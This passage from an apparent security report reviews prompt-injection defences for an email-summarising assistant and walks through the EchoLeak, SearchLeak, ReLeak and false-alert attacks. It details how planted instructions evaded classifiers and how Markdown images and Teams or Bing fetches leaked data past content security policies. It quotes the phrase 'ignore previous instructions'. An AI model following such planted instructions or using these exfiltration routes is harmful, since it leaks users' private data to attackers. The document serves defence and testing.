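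Their calendar example shows that security depends heavily on the policy. The planner has the reader check the emails for a meeting request. If there is one, the planner has the reader extract the event details, including the participants, and passes those details to the calendar tool without seeing them. A policy that checks only how the agent chose the tool would let through a guest added by prompt injection, so the firm would also need a rule that guests must come from a trusted source.

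### What each design forbids and what it costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must never be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle more or less strictly.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an injection can still do | What it costs |
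|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results returning to the model | Nothing through tool results | The model cannot summarise or search by meaning |
| Plan, then execute | New tool calls after the model has read untrusted text | Change the content of planned calls | The next step cannot depend on what the model reads |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the model processes another | Distort the result for its own document | The task must split into separate documents |
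| Dual LLM | Untrusted text reaching the planner | Distort the reader's answers | The planner cannot react freely to the text |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Tool calls outside the program | Distort values inside the program | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt influencing the final reply | Act through other text still in the context | The reply cannot draw on the user's exact wording |

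Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to limit an email and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. But one of their own examples is harder to protect this way. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. Hidden text in the email can request more information than the visible message does, and the assistant may conceal the extra data in its reply as non-printing characters, without any change to the plan to search, draft and send.

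These judgements come from case studies. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

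| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without policies and none on either agent with them. The policies therefore provide the security, and FIDES makes them more practical to use. They report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. If the four environments count equally, however, FIDES completes 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

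The office column is the most relevant to a mail assistant. FIDES without policies completed 63.5% of the office tasks, so 11.5 of the 16 points were lost before any policy applied. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the reader when it should have. With policies on, a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Current models are much stronger than either, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller today.

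The available comparison for CaMeL comes from a competing team. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max as both planner and reader. No attack succeeded, but the completion rate for clean tasks fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a subset of 200 cases, the average time rose nearly thirteenfold, from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how companies could deploy the system, puts the delay at over ten seconds when the reader processes ten emails. It reports that reusing known plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsers can cut both time and token use by up to half. It also suggests putting many texts into one reader prompt, which looks unwise for mail from strangers because one hostile message could distort the results for the others.

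A plain summary of an external message needs only the reader, so the firm can avoid most of this overhead by running the planner only when an employee's request combines reading with an action.

### A permitted tool with an attacker's argument

Checking which tool an agent calls does not protect the arguments passed to that tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Two of them, Progent and MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. They did little better than no defence against attacks that kept the right tool but changed an argument, such as an account number.

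ToolFence is a response to this weakness. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, sets the required source of every sensitive argument and limits how often the agent may use the tool. Ordinary software then checks each proposed call against the list. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the software allows one $100 payment to BillPay and refuses a $100 payment to "Mallory", even though the tool and the amount match.

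Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models. Their AgentDojo cases included 524 in which the attacker wanted the model to call a different tool and 85 in which the attacker wanted it to call the same tool with a different argument. Across six hand-written styles of attack, the attack success rate with Qwen3-max fell from 21.2% to zero, while completion of clean tasks fell by only two percentage points. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

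Long attacks were much harder to stop. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads an attacker's instructions across several records, so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the work. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on this benchmark from 76.3% to 29.4%, which is still far too high for a company to rely on ToolFence.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes software that checks recipients without planning each task first. Tools usually return a sender's address or a payment account in its own field, whereas planted instructions arrive in free text such as an email body. The software accepts a recipient if the user named it, or if a tool returned it in its own field and it does not also appear in free text. Some further rules and a model that reviews refusals can admit others. Guests on a calendar entry count as recipients. Under AgentDojo's standard attack,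 no action reached an attacker's target with any of the three models tested.

The firm's most likely attacker, a stranger who sends an email, is in a better position than that test assumes, because the stranger also supplies the address in the sender field. Hidden text could ask the assistant to "invite the sender", and the basic lookup would accept the address. Lim and colleagues' stress tests include an attacker who is also the sender, but their guarantee assumes that the attacker writes only free text. The firm's ban on outside guests doesn't depend on that assumption.

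*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check the agent's proposed tool calls. This auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a condensed record of earlier tool calls and the proposed call, but not the raw email. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails the check, the agent gets the reasons and one chance to correct it.

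Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45%. They tested agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, against seven hand-written attacks. The tests comprised 4,900 direct injections and 629 indirect ones from AgentDojo. The average utility loss matches the GPT-4o results without an attack, which show a loss of 2.9 points on the direct-injection tasks and none on AgentDojo. The most informative result for a mail assistant is the strongest indirect attack on GPT-4o, whose success rate fell from 45.14% to 0.69%. Clean tasks took about 1.4 times as long with the defence.

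*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups AgentVisor with CaMeL as designs that build boundaries into the system's structure. Unlike in CaMeL, however, a model makes the decision in AgentVisor. Attackers can still reach that model indirectly, through the arguments that a compromised agent proposes, and the agent's corrected call runs without a second audit. AgentVisor is therefore only an advisory check in OpenAI's sense.

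### The charge that these systems are too restrictive

Users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences against prompt injection and concluded that 34 cannot support this without human help. They place CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the seven that can. They also argue that common benchmarks hide the problem because the user's request fully specifies most of the tasks, so a defence can score well while ignoring what the agent reads.

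Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the restriction in exchange for security. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should ask which useful agents they can build within limits. Costa and colleagues add that many of FIDES's failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker who can edit the file would want.

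Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reply in *ROPE* that the user's request can determine which outside sources to trust. If a user asks the assistant to follow Alice's email, the mail system can verify that a message came from Alice. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted input sets a rule for where each sensitive argument must come from, such as "from the request" or "from the named sender". Ordinary software enforces these rules, and the agent can still change its plan.

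Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on outside content. An agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of clean tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defence, and at most 18.3% with any of three competing systems. Attacks against ROPE succeeded in 0.3% of cases. ROPE keeps much of the usefulness lost with the other systems, but the user has to name the source and the platform has to authenticate it.

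ToolFence is more flexible. When the agent needs a permission that is not on the original list, a separate model can grant it during the task. In the Llama test, removing this feature cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. However, Li and colleagues found that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary and obtain too broad a permission.

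The objection is therefore strongest for assistants that must follow instructions in documents. The firm's assistant mostly summarises messages and books meetings that employees request, so strict rules for guests and recipients would do little to reduce its usefulness.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee that the software will refuse any tool call that breaks a policy, whatever the model has read. This guarantee is much stronger than a low failure rate on a benchmark, but it depends on several assumptions.

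The policies must be right, and the software that enforces them must work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people assign FIDES's policies to tools and their outputs by hand. *CaMeLoT* criticises CaMeL's policies for covering only one call at a time, which makes it hard to express rules about a whole task, such as requiring the assistant to eventually report every entry it creates. The Copilot fault showed that enforcement software can fail without anyone noticing.

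The labels must be accurate too. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. The user's request counts as trusted, so an attacker who deceives the user can get around the checks. In one test, ToolFence accepted five unauthorised calls at its strictest settings, all from a task in which the request itself said the attacker's account belonged to the user's "new landlord".

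Even with correct policies and labels, FIDES blocks only direct flows of data. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. For example, if the agent creates a shared calendar entry only when a private message mentions a merger, an attacker who sees the entry can infer that the message mentions one. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would block almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

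The summary itself is the largest gap for a summariser, because a policy can check a guest list against the user's request but has nothing to check free text against. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, and they did not count attacks that only altered text as successes. ROPE excludes misleading replies from its scope, and SPILLWAY's guarantee does not cover injected text in an answer.

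A stricter policy would not help. FIDES can require every argument to come from a trusted source, but a summary of a stranger's email is untrusted by definition, so applying the same rule to replies would block the service the firm wants to provide. Fixed types help only a little, because a false amount is still a valid number. If the firm ran Gibney's test email through CaMeL, the manager could still read that the amount was EUR 46,200, even if the planner, interpreter and policies all worked as designed.

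## Cleaning the input and displaying the summary safely

The false amount in Gibney's test came from text that the recipient could not see, so the firm could stop that particular attack by removing hidden text before the email reaches the reader model. Cleaning the input this way makes some attacks harder, but it does not remove instructions written in visible sentences. The firm can also control how its software displays the model's answer on an employee's screen, which can block certain leaks completely, whatever the model writes.

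### Passing on only what the recipient can see

Most business email arrives as HTML, the markup language of web pages, with styling rules written in CSS. A simple converter discards the styling and keeps all the words, so white or zero-size text reaches the model looking like the rest of the message. In *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, Kumar recommends stripping hidden CSS, normalising Unicode and rejecting untrusted HTML. If the software strips the styling rules before it removes the hidden text, it can no longer tell which words were hidden.

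The cleaner therefore has to work out how the message would look and then drop any text that is transparent, close to zero in size, the same colour as its background or outside the visible area. This would have removed the notice that Gibney injected and kept the rest of the email.

It is not always easy to decide which text counts as visible. Heyes (2026), in *CSS:the bomb inside your inbox*, notes that webmail clients commonly display a sender's CSS inside their own trusted interface and rely on sanitising it first. If the firm's cleaner and its mail client treat a styling rule differently, text that the cleaner classes as visible may be hidden from the employee. Dark mode can also make white text readable. A stricter cleaner could defeat most styling tricks by rendering each message as a picture and running text recognition on it. But that is slow at 50,000 messages a day, and one misread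 digit would put a false amount in the summary even without an attacker.

Hidden text is not proof of an attack, because marketing emails often contain a hidden line that supplies the preview in the inbox list. The firm should therefore remove hidden text and summarise the rest, instead of rejecting the whole message.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. An attacker can put them inside a word so that a filter misses it, or use other invisible characters to spell out a whole message. Standard Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to one form, leaves zero-width characters in place, so the cleaner has to delete them in a separate step. Some have legitimate uses, for example in Persian spelling and in combined emoji, so a firm with Persian-speaking customers would need exceptions.

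The cleaner should also keep the headers apart from the body. Gibney's script merged them into one string, which lets a sender write a line in the body that looks like a second "From" or "Subject" field. Separate fields prevent the software from confusing the two, but the model may still confuse them. The sender also writes the real subject line and display name. A better design leaves the sender's address out of the prompt. The mail software already has the address and can print it above the summary, where the model's output can't change it.

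After all these steps, the attacker can still write an instruction in visible text. Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file can carry an indirect prompt injection. Cleaning does force the attacker to leave the instruction where the recipient could notice it, but many employees will read the summary instead of the email.

### Marking outside text as data

The software can mark the cleaned text so that the model has a better chance of treating it as material to summarise. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, comes from a research paper of March 2024, and Microsoft now offers it as part of its Prompt Shields product. It has three modes, each with an instruction to the model not to obey anything in the marked text:

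- **Delimiting** places a randomised marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words, as in "In^this^manner".
- **Encoding** converts the text into a scheme such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text before summarising it.

Randomising the marker stops a sender from writing the closing marker in the email and continuing with text that appears to come from the developer. Datamarking goes further because the software adds the special character throughout the email, including the attacker's text. Encoding separates the sources most visibly, but the model must decode the text accurately, and a mistake could corrupt a name or a number.

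Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which lowers the likelihood of an attack but does not prevent every one. That fits the role-confusion experiments, in which a text's style affected models more than its label did. Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest in *EchoLeak* that hard separation of trusted and untrusted content could have blocked the attack they studied, and propose tags around external content as one way to achieve it. Tags alone do not provide hard separation, for the same reason that delimiters and role labels do not. Marking takes little enough effort to be worth using, provided the firm checks on its own mail that the summaries stay accurate.

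### Why blocking known phrases fails

A filter that rejects phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" stops only attackers who use them. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026) describes a test email that contained an explicit instruction for Copilot to add a line to its answer. Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarise the message. When the testers placed a similar instruction in a longer, more natural email, Copilot in Teams produced a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

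Attackers can also avoid addressing the AI. The EchoLeak email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. It got past Microsoft's classifier, a model trained to recognise injections that is more flexible than a list of phrases. A filter broad enough to catch such an email would also catch much of the firm's ordinary mail, because business email is full of requests to collect files, check figures or keep something confidential.

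The same approach still worked in 2026. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that Cato AI Labs had found. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same instruction when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement.

Attackers can also easily evade phrase filters by encoding the phrases. Reddy and Gujral mention base64 and HTML entities (codes that stand for characters). The cleaner can decode HTML entities before it searches for anything, but it can't handle every encoding or language that a capable model can interpret.

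### How a summary can send data out

Most assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists, links and images. The application converts the Markdown to HTML, which the browser displays. If the model has read a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced that Markdown, so the application should handle it as cautiously as HTML from an unknown website.

An image is the most dangerous element because the browser fetches it automatically. Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant a question, and the assistant retrieves both a confidential price and an email containing a planted instruction. The model follows the instruction and adds an image to its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and includes the price as if it were part of a file name. When the browser requests the image, the server records the address, so the attacker gets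 the price even if the employee sees only a broken image.

A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. The attacker can make a click more likely by having the model label the link "View full document" or "Verify your account".

Before EchoLeak, a Microsoft post on Spotlighting had already described an email that, when summarised, makes the system search for messages about password resets and send out their contents through an image request.

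How much an image can leak depends on what the model has read in the session. When the firm's assistant summarises one external message with no search tool, the prompt contains little that the sender doesn't already know. An image request could still reveal when the employee had the message summarised and from which network address. If the assistant answers questions from the whole mailbox, the request could also carry anything the model has retrieved.

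### Controls on the display

The simplest remedy is to show summaries as plain text by default. The application inserts the model's answer as literal text, so the browser displays any image markup instead of loading the image. Many mail and chat programs automatically turn anything that looks like a web address into a link, so the developer has to switch that off too. Employees lose some formatting, but this matters little in a short summary.

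Employees may still need links to the messages behind an answer. The firm's software can create these links. The model writes only a reference such as "message 3", and the software looks up message 3 in its record of what it retrieved. The model never writes an address, so an attacker can't hide data in one.

If the firm wants headings and lists, it needs a sanitiser, which is software that removes dangerous markup. A reliable sanitiser breaks the model's text into its parts, keeps only permitted kinds such as paragraphs and bullet points, and builds the displayed page from those. This is safer than searching for forbidden forms, because the developer does not have to think of every way to write a link. The permitted list should exclude images from outside addresses. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that Gemini's sanitiser recognises external image addresses and does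 not render them, so EchoLeak's image route would not work there.

Assistants usually stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as the model produces it. The sanitiser has to process each piece before the browser receives it as markup, because the browser can request an image before the answer is complete.

A content security policy, which the web server sends with a page, lists the sources from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. If an image tag gets past the sanitiser, the browser still refuses to load the image from any source not on the list. However, a rule about images does not stop an employee from clicking a link, and a permitted server may fetch an address that the attacker supplies. The firm can display the summary in a separate frame whose policy permits no images, while the surrounding page keeps its icons and logos.

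These controls are deterministic in Microsoft's sense, meaning they can guarantee that a particular attack fails even though the model's behaviour is uncertain. The guarantee holds only where the controls run. If an employee copies the summary into a ticketing system that renders Markdown, inert text may become a working image, so that system needs its own sanitiser.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed how a series of partial controls can fail together. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the attack and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against its customers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the primary account.

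The attack required the victim to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, but not to open the email or click on anything. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections that looked like guides to staff onboarding, leave and other personnel matters, and repeated the instructions in each section. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but questions on various topics retrieved the email.

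The prompt then contained both the stranger's text and the employee's internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Microsoft had several controls that should have prevented the leak, and each one had a gap.

The classifier missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to be meant for the recipient. Copilot's next control was a filter that removed links to outside addresses from the answer. Markdown lets an author put the address directly after the link's text, or put a short label there and give the address elsewhere. The filter caught only the first form. Images can be written in the same two ways, and the filter missed labelled images too.

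Copilot's content security policy stopped the browser from loading an image directly from the attacker's server, so the researchers looked for a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch the address for them. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such requirement. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

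Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot did not mention the email in its answer.

Ravia says that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Willison describes it as an extended variant of an attack, already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into the address of a Markdown link.

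### SearchLeak

The SearchLeak attack reached Copilot through a link instead of an email's content. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes how one click could send an attacker an email's subject line, which often contains a security code. The attack could also expose calendar entries and company files. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the victim had to click. A security team that sorted flaws by score alone could easily have overlooked it.

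The attack started with a link to Copilot's search page. These links can include search text so that colleagues can share queries. Copilot treated this text as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot would carry them out with the victim's permissions. Input cleaning for email would not have helped, because the instructions arrived where the user's own request normally goes.

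The instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into an image address. Microsoft's sanitiser wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes the browser display markup as text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was still streaming, the browser rendered the image tag and sent the request, with the subject line in it.

The content security policy again blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search fetches the picture at a given address to find similar ones. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the subject line, and Bing requested that address. The policy had no effect on this second request because it came from Bing's servers.

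### Checks that would have exposed each link

Every link in the two chains corresponds to a test that needs only harmless data and a web server under the tester's control.

| Link in the chain | Check before release |
|---|---|
| **EchoLeak:** an outsider's email entered the same prompt as internal data | Send a long external email on many topics, ask about each, and record what else is in the prompt when the email appears |
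| The classifier missed instructions meant for the recipient | Rewrite every test message that the classifier blocks as an ordinary request to a colleague |
| The link and image filter missed the labelled form | Run every form of link and image that the display accepts through the filter |
| A permitted Teams service fetched outside addresses | Give each permitted service an address on the test server and watch for a request |
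| Copilot omitted the email from its sources | Compare the sources shown with the software's own record of what it retrieved |
| **SearchLeak:** search text in a link ran as a prompt | Open a link containing a harmless command and see whether Copilot acts before the user presses a key |
| The sanitiser ran after streaming | Record the browser's requests from the first character of the answer, not only the finished page |
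| A permitted Bing service fetched outside addresses | Repeat the Teams check for Bing |

Two of the SearchLeak checks had obvious precedents. Dolev Taler, the Varonis researcher who found SearchLeak, had already used a prompt in a link against the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web dates that report to August 2025 and the patch to January 2026. Ravia's 2025 account listed the image sources Copilot permitted, including Bing. After EchoLeak, someone could have tested each service on that list for the behaviour found in Teams.

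That would have been a lot of work, because the list had about 30 distinct entries and several allowed every subdomain of a large service. One entry covered all SharePoint sites, including any that an attacker might set up as an ordinary customer. A shorter list is easier to test, and a summary that displays no images doesn't need a list of image sources.

Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it also looks for variants when researchers report a flaw. Later attacks suggest that this search was incomplete. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 on CoSnitch, another Copilot attack that used malicious links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one of the three ReLeak attacks again put data into a Markdown image address and had Bing fetch the address. Microsoft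 patched the flaw on 15 November, five months after Varonis published SearchLeak.

In another ReLeak attack, Copilot created a document containing an outside address, and Microsoft's background software visited the address while processing the file. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The attack did not use the display or a browser, so a content security policy could not have helped. Addresses in files that an assistant writes therefore need the same restrictions as those in its on-screen answers. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by any of the three attacks.

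### False security alerts in trusted windows

An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the reader directly. In Permiso's Copilot tests, the planted text produced a normal summary followed by an "Action Required" section, which warned of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offered a link to secure the account. Employees learn to distrust such warnings in email, but this one appeared in Copilot's window with Copilot's formatting, and Permiso argues that users trust it as they trust the assistant.

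In some tests, Copilot also searched the victim's recent Teams messages and put what it found into the attacker's link. The data would reach the attacker only if the victim clicked the link. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within a week. Microsoft traced part of the cause to the way some mail clients displayed content and handled links. It finished distributing the patch on 11 March and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day.

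Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, extended the attack to web pages. The testers added text to a page, opened it in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. The added text made ChatGPT follow its summary with a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, along with a working link. The attack worked on a GitHub project page and on an ordinary website the testers had built. Permiso attributes the flaw to ChatGPT's display of untrusted content, not to Firefox.

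ChatGPT also automatically loaded images from the attacker's server. The server received the user's network address, browser type and the time of the summary, which is enough to confirm that a particular target had the page summarised. In another version, the image was a QR code. A user who scans it with a phone loses the computer's protections, including the preview of a link's address and the password manager's check of the website's name.

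OpenAI first responded on 30 April, saying it could not reproduce the problem from the details provided. After Permiso sent a fuller report, OpenAI classified it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an existing report. Permiso reported no fix when it published.

Displaying summaries as plain text would remove working links and QR codes from false alerts, and a permanent heading such as "Summary of an email from outside the company" would make the source clearer. The firm can also keep genuine security notices out of the summary window and tell employees that any alert there is false. But employees would still see the wording of a false alert. The alert in the July 2025 Gemini demonstration gave a support number to call, which works just as well in plain text.

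## Isolating the code and tools a model runs

Showing summaries as plain text stops an employee's browser from acting on what the model writes, but some assistants pass the model's text to software that does act on it. Suppose a supplier emails the sales manager a spreadsheet of 4,000 invoices, and she asks the assistant for the unpaid total. A model can easily make mistakes when it adds thousands of figures token by token, so developers usually have it write a short program, which the firm's server then runs. The supplier's file can now influence code that runs inside the company. The firm's sessions for external mail had no tools, so a session that can run code needs its own limits.

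### What the sandbox surrounds

The model itself only emits text. The harness turns that text into action:

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example the name of a tool called `run_python` followed by a program.
2. The harness reads the request, compares it with its rules and, for some tools, asks a person to approve it.
3. The harness starts a process that runs the program. Unless something limits the process, it has every right of the account that started it.
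4. The harness adds the program's output to the prompt, and the model continues.

The sandbox surrounds the process in step 3, not the model, and checks in step 2 cannot replace it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot see or control what the command then launches. For example, installing a software package looks routine, but the package can run whatever code its author included. Limits in the operating system cover every process, however it started.

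Tools that only write files need limits too. If the model can change a settings file that another program later executes, it can run code without a command tool. The firm should also sandbox the converter that extracts text from attachments, because a flaw in the converter could let a hostile file run code without involving the model.

### Process limits

Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest kind of sandbox runs a program as an ordinary process and has the kernel block some of these calls.

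On macOS, a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt restricts a process to the operations permitted by a profile. Linux has several mechanisms that developers combine. Bubblewrap gives a process a view of the file system that contains only the folders chosen by the developer. Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports without needing administrator rights, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp.

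The process still shares the host's kernel and often much of its disk. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documents the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, commands can write only inside the current project but can read almost the whole computer. Code can escape such a sandbox only through a flaw in the kernel or a gap in the sandbox's rules.

Process limits add very little overhead. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured a sandbox they had built from Landlock and seccomp. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in the sandbox, roughly 5 more than without it, while Docker, a container system, took about 44 times as long. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

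Wang and Zheng also ran ten access checks, all of which gave the intended result. For example, the sandbox blocked processes beyond a limit of four and stopped a program that exceeded 64 MB of memory. These checks confirm that the rules work, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng consider cgroups, the Linux kernel's own resource limits, stronger than their own limits against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the machine's resources. They exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

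Process limits therefore suit a developer's own computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. They can also help separate reading from acting. Sandlock can chain processes with different limits, so that the one reading a stranger's text has no network access and the one with network access cannot open private files. The limits do not check the text that passes between the processes.

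### Containers

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network settings, usually from a prepared image that runs the same way on any server. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. An attacker can escape through a flaw in that kernel or in the runtime, the software that sets up the container.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on one server, running 28 checks for details of the host that a program inside the sandbox could read. The container product revealed ten, including the serial numbers of the server's disks. Its runtime, runc, had four published flaws in the two years to May 2026, all of which allowed some form of escape. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws over the same period, and any that an ordinary program can trigger may be exploitable from inside a container.

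The product made matters worse by running its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off several standard protections. A well-configured container should be safer, but it would still share the host's kernel. A plain container makes sense for code that the company has reviewed, or inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself. In the set-up that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, it could make only 84 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor's kernel first and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach. The sandbox revealed two host details out of 28. gVisor had three published flaws in the two years, none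 of which allowed an escape to the host.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that pure calculation runs at full speed, while system calls, network traffic and work with many small files are slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, gives figures for real agents. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reading by 20 to 40%. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model, so users would hardly notice the difference.

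A reimplemented kernel can also break programs that rely on specific details of Linux. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 74,379 side-by-side runs of coding tasks. The pass rate was 86.78% under runc, and under gVisor it rose from 85.18% to 86.91% after Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found. The two systems are now practically equal on this work, though a company with unusual software should run its own comparison.

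Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor to small virtual machines partly because it runs inside ordinary rented servers, while the alternatives they considered needed physical ones. The documentation of Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container manager Kubernetes, similarly recommends gVisor where the host does not support nested virtualisation, and virtual machines where each sandbox needs a separate kernel.

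### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and emulated hardware. The virtual machine monitor, which emulates the hardware, runs on the host. To reach the host, an attacker who controls everything inside the machine still has to find a flaw in the monitor or in the virtualisation support beneath it.

MicroVMs reduce this target by emulating only a few devices. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the monitor Firecracker used 13 kinds of system call on the host under both light and heavy work, while the container used up to 62. Firecracker also revealed none of the 28 host details. Its first two published escape-type flaws of the period appeared in 2026, but nobody had demonstrated a complete takeover of a host with either. Another monitor, libkrun, had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour, because its developers do no automated testing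 with malformed input and flaws may have gone unnoticed.

Choosing the strongest type of isolation does not guarantee a strong product. One microVM product let ordinary programs inside the virtual machine access a virtualisation device, which greatly increased what attackers could target. Products also took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt fixes from the monitor or runtime they were built on. A buyer should therefore ask which version of the monitor or runtime a product uses and how quickly the supplier updates it.

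Start-up times need similar care, because a sandbox may not be usable as soon as it boots. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives every agent job its own microVM, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The newsletter The Code tested a hosted Firecracker sandbox in August 2026 and found that it took 610 milliseconds to become usable, against a claimed boot time of 150 milliseconds. This was one informal test, but *Readie* (2026), a proposal for faster sandboxes, attributes long start-up times to loading software libraries and data. It avoids much of the delay by starting from a memory snapshot with these already loaded.

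Virtual machines can also be awkward to use. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, including the authors' own. In 23 tests of what a developer could do inside them, two passed 19 and the other three passed 12.

### Choosing between them

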